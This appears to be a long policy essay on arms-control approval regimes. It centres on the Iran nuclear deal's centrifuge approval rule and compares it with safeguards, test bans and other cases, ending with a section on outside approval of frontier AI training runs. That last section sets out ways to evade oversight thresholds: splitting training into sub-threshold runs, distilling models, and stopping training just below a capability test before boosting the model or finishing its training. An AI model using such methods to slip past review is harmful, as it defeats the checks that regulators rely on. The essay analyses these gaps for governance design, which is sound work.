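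The rule was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded that July with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The eight participants, including Iran, each had one vote on a Joint Commission that ran the deal.

### From computer model to prototype

Paragraph 43 of *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear chapter as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), let Iran model new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. But for ten years, Iran had to give the commission a full presentation and get its approval before moving such a project to a prototype for mechanical testing. Mechanical testing means spinning a machine without uranium to see whether it holds together.

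Another paragraph of the deal listed the centrifuge types that Iran could already test and barred it from building or testing any others. Iran therefore could not avoid the approval rule by calling a new centrifuge an improved version of an old one, unless the other governments agreed with that description.

Suppose engineers in Tehran had simulated a promising new centrifuge in 2017. They could have refined the design for as long as they liked without telling anyone. To build a prototype, Iran would have had to present the project to the commission and wait for approval. Paragraph 43 set no deadline for an answer and no criteria for judging the request, so one government could have held it up indefinitely by asking for more information. If the commission had agreed, Iran could have spun the prototype at only two sites, Natanz and a research centre in Tehran. Even then, Iran apparently could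 not have fed uranium into it, because the deal limited uranium tests to four listed centrifuge types for the same ten years.

Although the IAEA could not monitor simulations, it could monitor centrifuge parts. Iran had to declare the equipment it used to make rotor tubes and bellows (the flexible joints between tubes) and let the agency monitor that equipment continuously. Inspectors could also count and number every tube and bellows in the country. To build an unapproved prototype, Iran would have had to make the parts in a secret workshop or take them from the inventory, leaving a shortfall.

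The centrifuges' output makes the stakes clearer. It is measured in separative work units (SWU), which quantify the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium's other isotopes. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) gives the estimated output of Iran's oldest model and the output Iranian officials claimed for later ones. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of the oldest centrifuges, and the third column shows how many newer ones would match their combined output.

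| Type | SWU a year | Machines needed to match 5,060 IR-1s | Position under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.8 (estimated) | 5,060 | Could enrich uranium |
| IR-6 | 10 (claimed) | About 400 | Testing only |
| IR-8 | 20 to 24 (claimed) | About 170 to 200 | Testing only |
| IR-9 | 40 to 50 (claimed) | About 80 to 100 | Not listed, so a prototype needed approval |

Iran's claims about output are probably too high. It claimed 6 SWU for two earlier models, while some outside experts estimated 3 or 4. Even at half the claimed output, fewer than 210 IR-9s could do the work of all 5,060 older machines.

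### Other work that needed approval

Iran also needed the commission's agreement for several other kinds of work.

| Activity | What needed approval | How long the rule was to last |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor at Arak | The final design, the fuel design and the design of its laboratories | Once, before construction |
| Hot cells, the shielded chambers for handling radioactive material | Any larger than 6 cubic metres | 15 years |
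| Uranium-metal fuel for the Tehran reactor | Any research | From year 10 to year 15, after a complete ban |
| Equipment that could help to develop a bomb | Certain detonation systems, high-speed cameras and flash X-ray cameras, for non-nuclear uses only | No end date |
| Enrichment work with foreigners | All of it, including exports of equipment | 15 years |

Approval of the Arak reactor came with help. Iran's original design could have produced plutonium well suited to bombs, so Iran removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. The other governments agreed to help design and build a replacement that would produce much less of it. The commission aimed to finish its review within three months of receiving the final design. If it took longer, Iran could start a formal dispute. Paragraph 43 did not spell out this right for centrifuges.

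For a few activities, Iran only had to tell the commission what it planned. These included the research projects at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant that the deal converted into a physics centre.

### Who could refuse

Most decisions required consensus, according to the EEAS's *Annex IV*. Any participant could therefore veto a new centrifuge, and if the participants disagreed, Iran could not build it. Russia and China could not outvote the United States on Iran's behalf. No government in the earlier cases had given so many others, including one it regarded as an enemy, such strong power over research on its own soil.

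The deal used a different rule for disputes over IAEA access to places Iran had not declared, because Iran could have blocked any visit if consensus had been required. Iran and the agency had 14 days from the agency's request to agree on access or another way of settling the question. If they failed, the commission had up to seven days to advise what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days to do it, making 24 days in all.

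The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held exactly the five votes needed to require access to a site, so Iran, Russia and China could not block it together. After the United States left in 2018, the four remaining Western members needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran itself. The withdrawal therefore weakened the inspection rules as well as the bargain over sanctions.

The 24 days were much longer than the five days a state has to prepare for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Traces of uranium are very hard to remove in 24 days, but Iran might have been able to clear away computers or small explosives experiments. As with the IAEA's special inspections, nobody could force Iran to let inspectors in. If Iran had ignored the commission's advice, the other governments would have had to respond with sanctions or something harsher.

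### The procurement channel

Iran could not legally evade the limits by buying sensitive equipment abroad. A foreign government that wanted to allow such a sale had to send a proposal to the UN Security Council. The EEAS's *Information on the Procurement Channel* explains that the Council passed the proposal to a Procurement Working Group, made up of Iran and the six other national governments, and made the final decision after hearing the group's recommendation. This channel covered both nuclear goods and "dual-use" ones, such as machine tools that could make parts for either cars or centrifuges.

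Each member of the group had 20 working days to approve or reject a proposal, and could ask for ten more. Silence counted as consent. If Germany proposed selling pressure gauges to an Iranian refinery, five members approved, and the other two never answered, the group would recommend approval after 30 working days. If one of the two objected, the proposal would fail unless at least two members referred it to the full commission within five working days. The commission then had ten working days to decide, again by consensus, so the objector could block the proposal again. The recommendation had to reach the Security Council within 35 working days, or 45 if the commission had taken up the case.

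The default for imports was therefore the opposite of the default for centrifuge research. A busy or undecided government held up a new prototype by doing nothing, but it had to object by a deadline to stop a sale. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* calls the short deadlines a major weakness, noting that Iran had used the car, oil and dental industries as fronts for buying equipment and that reviewers needed time to investigate each buyer. Exporting governments could also check how Iran was using dual-use goods, but only after Iran had received them.

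By December 2024 the channel had handled 52 proposals from five countries, according to the *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024), written by the diplomat who followed the deal for the Security Council. The channel approved 37 and rejected five, and exporters withdrew the other ten. It therefore approved 88% of the proposals it decided on, although some exporters may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal. Proposals took 50 calendar days on average.

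The channel kept operating after most of the trade it was meant to control had ended. Before the American withdrawal, a report to the UN Security Council (2017) recorded ten proposals under review in a single reporting period. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) recorded none between December 2024 and May 2025. The working group still met five times in those months, bringing its total to 99 meetings.

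### What Iran received, and for how long it was bound

Iran accepted these controls under heavy pressure. The Security Council had imposed sanctions from 2006, and American and European measures in 2012 roughly halved Iran's oil exports. The Stuxnet cyberattack had sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, and Israel and the United States had repeatedly hinted at air strikes.

But Iran also had bargaining power. It had installed nearly 20,000 centrifuges by 2015, and the other governments dropped their demand that it stop enriching uranium altogether. In return for the limits, the Security Council ended its sanctions resolutions, and the United States and the EU lifted their main nuclear-related sanctions on oil and banking. Iran also gained help with the Arak reactor and a promise of fuel for the Tehran reactor.

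Most of the limits were temporary. They ran from January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| Planned date | What would change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Iran could begin making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors |
| July 2024 | Iran could test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s |
| October 2025 | The Security Council resolution behind the deal would expire |
| January 2026 | Approval of new centrifuge types and the cap of 5,060 IR-1s would end |
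| January 2031 | The limits of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kg on the stockpile would end, as would the ban on enriching at Fordow |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows would end |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium from mines would end |

The commission's power to refuse a new centrifuge would have ended ten years before the IAEA stopped counting centrifuge parts. Iran had agreed to be inspected for much longer than it had agreed to seek prior approval, and its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA had no end date.

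### How the deal fell apart

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year while European governments looked for ways to keep trade going. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, starting with those on the size of its enriched uranium stockpile and the level of enrichment. In September it stopped observing the limits on centrifuge research.

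Iran soon introduced new machines. Voûte and Lincy record that after November 2019 it tested two variants of the IR-8 that were not on the deal's list. Iranian journalists visiting Natanz in November 2019 saw an IR-9, and by February 2021 Iran was testing one with uranium. By then Iran was also moving listed models from research to production. In April 2021 it began using IR-4s and IR-6s to enrich uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% usually used in weapons.

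Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and later removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed for the deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran was making. Frazier reports that by October 2024 the agency estimated Iran's stockpile at 6,604 kg of enriched uranium. The deal allowed 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, so Iran had more than 30 times the permitted amount.

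Each side said the other had broken the deal first. Iran described its steps as a lawful and reversible response to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic benefits. Britain, France and Germany replied that they had tried to preserve the deal, and that Iran had twice refused terms that would have brought the United States back. Both sides used paragraph 36 of the main text to justify their own violations. The paragraph was meant to discourage violations by letting a participant stop performing its commitments if a complaint about another went unresolved.

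Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

Britain, France and Germany then used snapback, the deal's strongest penalty. A participant could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. The three governments gave notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the power expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. Russia argued that the three governments had lost the right to use snapback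 by violating the deal themselves.

### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. On 18 June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (Associated Press, 2026) cites American officials as saying that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

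The two sides disagreed almost at once about inspections. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said the visits would happen only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed in July, and Trump declared the memorandum over. Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) reported that the 60 days ran out on 17 August with no talks under way.

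Very little inspection remains. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but they have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. They can no longer verify 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. The agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran disclosed the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

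Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state television, reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim. Grossi maintains that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's safeguards agreement still binds it, but a government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason to keep its uranium's location secret.

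### Whether the approvals worked

Defenders of the deal can point to Iran's conduct before the United States left. Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* describes how the IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had removed its excess centrifuges, cut its uranium stockpile and disabled the old Arak core. Iran twice exceeded its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, by less than a tonne each time, but it did not hide this and shipped the excess abroad. The recorded tests of unlisted centrifuges came only after Iran had stopped receiving most of what it had been promised. On this reading, the approval rule worked until the United States abandoned the exchange that supported it.

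Critics answer that the deal only delayed the programme. Iran kept its engineers and went on testing the IR-6 and IR-8, and within two years of dropping the limits it was enriching to 60% with advanced machines. The IR-9 appeared about two months after Iran dropped its research limits. Engineers could hardly have designed such a large machine from scratch in that time, so they probably did much of the work while the approval rule was in force. Paragraph 43 allowed this design work as long as they did it on computers. If everyone had complied with the deal, Iran could have built the IR-9 without anyone's approval starting in January 2026.

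The two readings are compatible. The limits held, and the governments that negotiated them knew they were gaining time. Ten years might have been enough to negotiate something longer, but the full arrangement lasted only 28 months. That is also too short to show much about how Iran would have responded to a refusal. The commission's work was confidential unless it decided otherwise, so it could have turned down a prototype without the public knowing.

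Iran claimed that its later steps were reversible. It could dilute the uranium or ship it abroad, as it did in 2015, but what its engineers learned by building and running advanced centrifuges is much harder to reverse. A new agreement could restore the approval rule, but Iran would already know how to make several of the machines the rule was meant to delay.

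## What made states accept, case against case

Iran let seven other participants veto its new centrifuges, but the nuclear powers never let anyone veto a bomb test. The table compares the seven arrangements on the points most likely to explain such differences.

| Case | Who was bound | What outsiders could decide | Default rule | What the state received | How compliance was checked | What happened under strain |
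|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Whether material had stayed in peaceful use | The work goes ahead | Nuclear cooperation, assurance about neighbours | Accounts, seals, cameras, visits | Iraq hid a programme, North Korea left |
| Consent rights | Japan and South Korea | Whether to reprocess or enrich US-linked fuel | No work without US approval, until Japan won advance consent | Fuel, reactors, military protection | IAEA safeguards | Japan kept its plant, South Korea gave one up |
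| Test bans | Most states, including nuclear powers | Nothing about a single test | Under the 1996 treaty, no inspection without 30 votes | Less fallout, the same limits on rivals | Satellites and seismic stations | Tests moved underground, the 1996 treaty is not in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 members | Whether to stop an inspection or let a state keep a former weapons plant | The inspection goes ahead, the plant is destroyed | The same limits on rivals | Routine visits, with challenge inspections in reserve | Accusations, but no challenge inspections |
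| Montreal exemptions | Members still wanting a banned chemical | How much, and for what use | The ban applies | Time to adapt, trade, and money for poorer members | Government reports and expert review | A deadlock, then a large American exemption |
| Smallpox research | The United States and Russia | Each project using live virus | The project does not start | Continued possession of the virus | WHO visits about every two years | The US left WHO but admitted its inspectors |
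| Iran deal | Iran | New centrifuges, a reactor design, sensitive imports | No new centrifuge, but imports pass if reviewers stay silent | Sanctions relief, help with a reactor | IAEA visits and counts of parts | The US left, then Iran dropped the limits |

Japan, South Korea and Iran let outsiders refuse permission for work that the three states considered vital. All three depended on the governments that held this power or faced heavy pressure from them. The United States and Russia also let outsiders refuse permission, but only for pesticides, cleaning solvents and smallpox experiments, where a refusal would have done them little harm. The strongest states accepted bans, ceilings and inspections for their own weapons, but never a rule that others must approve each project.

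### Weakness, low stakes and substitutes

None of these states accepted a veto over vital work unless it was weak or dependent on others. But neither condition guarantees acceptance. North Korea refused special inspections in 1993, although it was far weaker than the countries demanding them. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites since 2025, even though it has more to fear from the United States than it did in 2015. Pressure seems to work best when a government believes that giving in will end the pressure.

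A state with little to lose needs much less pressure to accept. The United States accepted challenge inspections for chemical weapons, which its own law already required it to destroy. But it rejected inspections for biological weapons, which it had also renounced, to protect other secrets. A state's potential loss therefore includes everything outsiders could stop or see, which can be worth much more than the banned activity.

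Low stakes would be a circular explanation if the only evidence that smallpox research mattered little were that two governments let WHO approve it. A review commissioned by WHO provides separate evidence. It found in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

States give up even less when they have a substitute for what is restricted, as they did for methyl bromide and for most smallpox research. But a good substitute can also make a limit less effective, as underground testing did after 1963. Substitutes were not enough in 1999, when the US Senate rejected a complete test ban even though American laboratories had computer models and data from more than 1,000 explosions. Iran accepted limits on advanced centrifuges for ten years, although its only substitute was its slower, older ones.

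### Equal terms, payment, shocks and exits

Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it lets five members keep nuclear weapons. Equal terms seem to matter mainly between states strong enough to refuse a deal. The Soviet Union objected to unequal terms in 1946 and again in the later talks on chemical weapons. Even identical rules can have unequal effects, because an inspector learns more in a secretive country than in one where newspapers have already published much of the information.

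Some states had leverage but less to gain from the limit itself, and they agreed in return for money or sanctions relief. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members had agreed to create a fund, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without being paid. The Iran deal showed that such incentives are better at getting consent than at maintaining it.

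Shocks have a mixed record of producing agreements. The Antarctic ozone loss, the Cuban missile crisis and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme all came shortly before new agreements. But the destruction of Hiroshima did not produce agreement in 1946, and the exposure of the Soviet germ weapons programme did not lead to inspections. WHO's oversight of smallpox research followed a success, the eradication of the disease. A shock may help most when governments already have a weak system that they can strengthen. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

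An easy exit, such as the withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban, probably makes a limit less frightening. But exits are too common to explain much about why states accepted, since most of these arrangements, including several that failed, expire after some years or let a state leave. The difficulty of leaving also varies widely. A country that depends on imported fuel may have a legal right to leave but be unable in practice to use it.

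### Sites and secrets

The number of sites affects how well inspectors can do their job more than it affects whether a government will let them in. Checking is easier when sites are few and hard to hide, as with the two laboratories that hold all the authorised smallpox virus, or a commercial enrichment plant, which is a large building. But governments also accepted inspections across the chemical industry, which has many sites, while North Korea refused visits to just two sites, both visible in satellite photographs.

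What else inspectors might learn at a site matters more. Most of the successful checks limited this, for example through managed access at chemical sites and agreed measuring points at nuclear ones. In 1963, by contrast, Khrushchev feared that inspectors looking for secret tests would discover how weak his country was.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states avoid arms control because inspections can reveal more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that states fear cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by admitting inspectors.

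A deal must therefore meet two requirements. Inspections have to reveal enough that cheating does not pay, and they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking or building up its own forces. In words, the two inequalities are:

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal lost ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

value of attacking with what inspectors have learned + value of expelling them and arming ≤ total value to share

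An invented example shows how they work. Two governments dispute something worth 10 units a year. Each values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, so the whole future is worth 100 units. The first government could spend 1 unit a year on a secret weapon, with a 10% chance of success each year. If the two fought now, the first would end up with 30 units and its rival with 65, and the fighting would waste the other 5. With the weapon, the first could get 70 units from a war.

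An attempt to build the weapon has a 10% chance of success, and the rival always discovers a success. Its satellites also detect 30% of failed attempts, so it discovers 37% of all attempts. The most the rival can offer for good behaviour is the 5 units that fighting would waste. Losing them next year is equivalent to losing 4.5 now, so a state that cheats expects to lose 37% of 4.5, or about 1.67 units. It expects to gain 2.6 units, which is a 10% chance of 40 extra units, discounted by a year, minus the 1 unit the attempt uses up. Because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, satellites alone cannot support a deal.

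Now suppose inspectors detect 70% of failed attempts. In one version of the example, they visit an isolated plant, and what they learn there would help the rival only slightly in a war. In the other version, the plant is on a missile base.

| | Isolated plant | Plant on a missile base |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival would gain in a war from the inspections | 1 | 5 |
| Expected loss from cheating | 3.29 | 3.29 |
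| Expected gain from cheating | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| Rival's value from attacking next year | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Inspected state's value from expelling inspectors and arming | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Sum of the last two values | 89.0 | 92.6 |
| Value to share from next year on | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Can there be a deal? | Yes | No |

Inspections deter cheating in both versions. But at the missile base, the two governments would together need 92.6 units to prefer the deal to breaking it, and only 90 are available. Fewer inspections would not solve this. If what the inspectors give away rises in proportion to the extra cheating they detect, the base needs a detection rate of at least 62% to deter cheating, but any rate above about 47% would give away too much. At the isolated plant, any rate above roughly 55% would work.

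In this model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing useful in a war and the rival could react before the other side had done much arming. If the chance of building the weapon doubled to 20% a year, the sum would be 91.7 even if inspections revealed nothing useful, and the deal would fail. In the 1970s, South Korea's proposed plutonium plant raised the danger that the country could arm before others reacted, which helps explain why an offer of unlimited access did not satisfy American officials. The right to inspect is enough when other governments have time to respond to what inspectors find, but otherwise they have reason to demand the power to refuse the plant itself.

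Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to agree limits on aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and lead France to doubt Britain's promise of protection against Germany.

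Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because the office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* makes the more general argument that when everyone already expects a state to arm, it refuses inspection to avoid giving an enemy an advantage in war.

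The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can make inspections easier to accept. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less risky. They concluded that their generals were resisting largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would barely affect the balance of power.

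The theory fits the Iran deal fairly well. Inspectors had regular access to enrichment plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, although they could in principle have used the 24-day procedure to get into those bases. The theory does less to explain why governments want limits. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that this question comes before the technical problem of enforcement. No inspection arrangement would have produced a deal with Stalin if he was determined to have a bomb.

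### Technologies with both civil and military uses

The conflict between detection and secrecy is much worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

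| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since the 1970s: no agreements limiting them |

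Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" and expect artificial intelligence to fall there too. Satellites moved into it as they developed. In 1967 governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were confident they could recognise a satellite carrying one. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses both relied on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons.

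Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, but it is isolated from most other military work. In 1967 West German officials worried about industrial secrets but mentioned no wider military danger from Soviet inspectors. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The study covers 24 technologies over 29 periods. Vaynman and Volpe grade 23 of the 29 cases as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. None counts against it, which is a little suspicious when the same people classified the technologies and judged the results. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology get identical scores: both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, a narrow role in the armed forces and a wide one in industry. Yet the study puts only biotechnology in the dead zone. That matches what happened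 but does not follow from the scores, so the theory does not explain why governments accepted inspectors for chemical technology but not for biotechnology. The company secrets in biological samples may explain more of the difference.

Vaynman, who co-wrote both studies, also gives two explanations for the missile agreements of the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. Military missiles went into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so photographs would have revealed more even if satellites had not improved. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

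### Two centuries of agreements

A much larger collection of cases comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database, first released in June 2024, of arms control agreements since 1817. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines the database's 128 agreements up to 2021. Nearly 40% have no oversight. The rest let members raise concerns with each other, require them to report on themselves, or give someone the right to verify what they say.

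Only about a quarter of the agreements provide for verification. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, also uses 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. In agreements between two parties, the governments inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements with more parties, governments inspect each other under 53% of mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty carry out 26%, and existing organisations such as the IAEA carry out 21%. These percentages are shares of mechanisms, so one treaty with many mechanisms can count for more than several treaties with few.

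Two rivals can take turns inspecting each other, but that becomes unmanageable with 100 members. An international body avoids this problem and can make an accusation look less political. Such bodies handle nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although the right to request one under the Chemical Weapons Convention has gone unused for decades. They also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as governments that inspect each other. Only two-party agreements forbid interference with another state's satellites and other national technical means.

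States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of only two from the 2010s, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues argue that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman would disagree, since in their view good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The decline fits either view, because the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* reports a sharp deterioration in US-Russian cooperation, which would reduce trust and also make each side more afraid of what the other might do with its secrets.

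Wan and colleagues' figures show that inspection is uncommon. None of their oversight levels includes a power to refuse permission, so the figures do not show how much rarer prior approval is.

### What seven cases cannot prove

Nine conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, and seven cases can illustrate at most seven. The conditions also tend to occur together. Smallpox research involves low stakes, few sites, partial substitutes and similar rules for both rivals, so nobody can tell from this case alone which persuaded Washington and Moscow. The cases are not fully independent either. As Wasil and colleagues note, governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, and the Iran deal relied on the IAEA's inspectors.

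Most of these cases also ended in some kind of agreement, which biases the comparison. Finding that every successful arrangement protected secrets would mean little if most failed proposals had protected them too. Researchers can reduce this bias by including failures, as Coe and Vaynman do. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, compiled data on every agreement proposed since 1945, whether or not it took effect. But no dataset can include the limits that officials never proposed because they were sure of refusal. Signatures can also be misleading evidence of acceptance. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 announced that it was withdrawing (Alva Myrdal Centre 2026).

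Comparisons are more informative when fewer things differ between the cases. In July 1963 Khrushchev rejected a test ban with inspections, then within days accepted a narrower one without them. The country, the leader and the weapon were the same, so the inspections very probably made the difference. The United States accepted inspectors for chemical weapons, but four years after that treaty took effect it refused them for biological weapons, though a new president had taken office in between. Japan and South Korea faced the same supplier in the same decade with different results, but they differed in too many other ways to isolate one cause.

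### Power and mutual interest

If power explains these arrangements, strong states should write rules that bind weaker ones, and the rules should loosen as the weaker states gain strength. South Korea's missile limits fit that pattern, and so does the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five countries from its main duty. If mutual interest explains the arrangements, strong states should also bind themselves, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

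Governments often have both motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes agreements meant to reduce arms, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared such challenges could lead to war. On this view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty served both Washington and Moscow by limiting other countries. Many of those countries also had a reason to want the treaty, since they sought assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb.

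Some sceptics think rivals have too little in common for such arrangements to work. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while its opponents want to undermine it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. This scepticism goes too far as a general rule, since the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles under the 1987 treaty and let American inspectors check. But it is close to the truth about vetoes, because no state in the seven cases that could supply and defend itself let a rival block work it considered vital.

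## Whether outsiders could see and judge successor training

No strong state has let an outside body block its own vital work. If the leading AI states agreed to let one refuse a training run, they would still have to define which runs need permission. The body would have to detect undeclared runs, and its reviewers would have to tell a safe plan from a dangerous one.

### What would need approval

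Most proposals would apply their rules to training above a certain amount of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform during training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority to approve training in advance, and four set numerical limits. The limits above which they would ban training altogether range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

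A developer could stay under such a threshold by splitting its training into smaller runs. In a hypothetical case, it wants to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations on a new model, but any run above 10²⁶ needs approval. It trains a general model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, makes six copies, and trains each copy in one subject, such as coding, with another 0.3 × 10²⁶. It then uses a final 0.3 × 10²⁶ to train a single model to imitate all six. The runs total 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but none of them needs approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists further training and imitation among four ways to get round a compute threshold. The other two are enlarging a small model after its initial training and giving a finished model more computing time for each question.

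Regulators could instead add up all the compute used to make a model and the models it came from. They would then have to decide how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward a model trained on its outputs. Developers often train on text that earlier models wrote, so a strict rule could put even small models over the threshold.

A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Suppose developers need approval for any model that solves more than half of a set of AI research problems. A developer could stop training when the model solves 48%, pass the check, and then let the model try each problem 20 times and keep the best answer. It could also postpone the last stage of training until after the test.

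The third possible trigger is the share of research that AI does, but that share depends on what regulators count. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). With a threshold of half the work, the company would need approval if regulators counted code written by AI, but not if they counted only the changes AI made alone, which were about 12%. Anthropic's figures also fall on either side of half, at more than 80% of merged code and 26% of research "led" by Claude. A developer could also lower AI's share on paper by having an engineer click "approve" on every change.

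Total training compute, including the compute used to train a model's predecessors, is probably the best trigger for review because inspectors have some way to check it. Capability test results could then determine whether a run continues. AI's share of the work would be useful to include in an application, but it is too easy to redefine to serve as a legal threshold.

### How quickly a threshold ages

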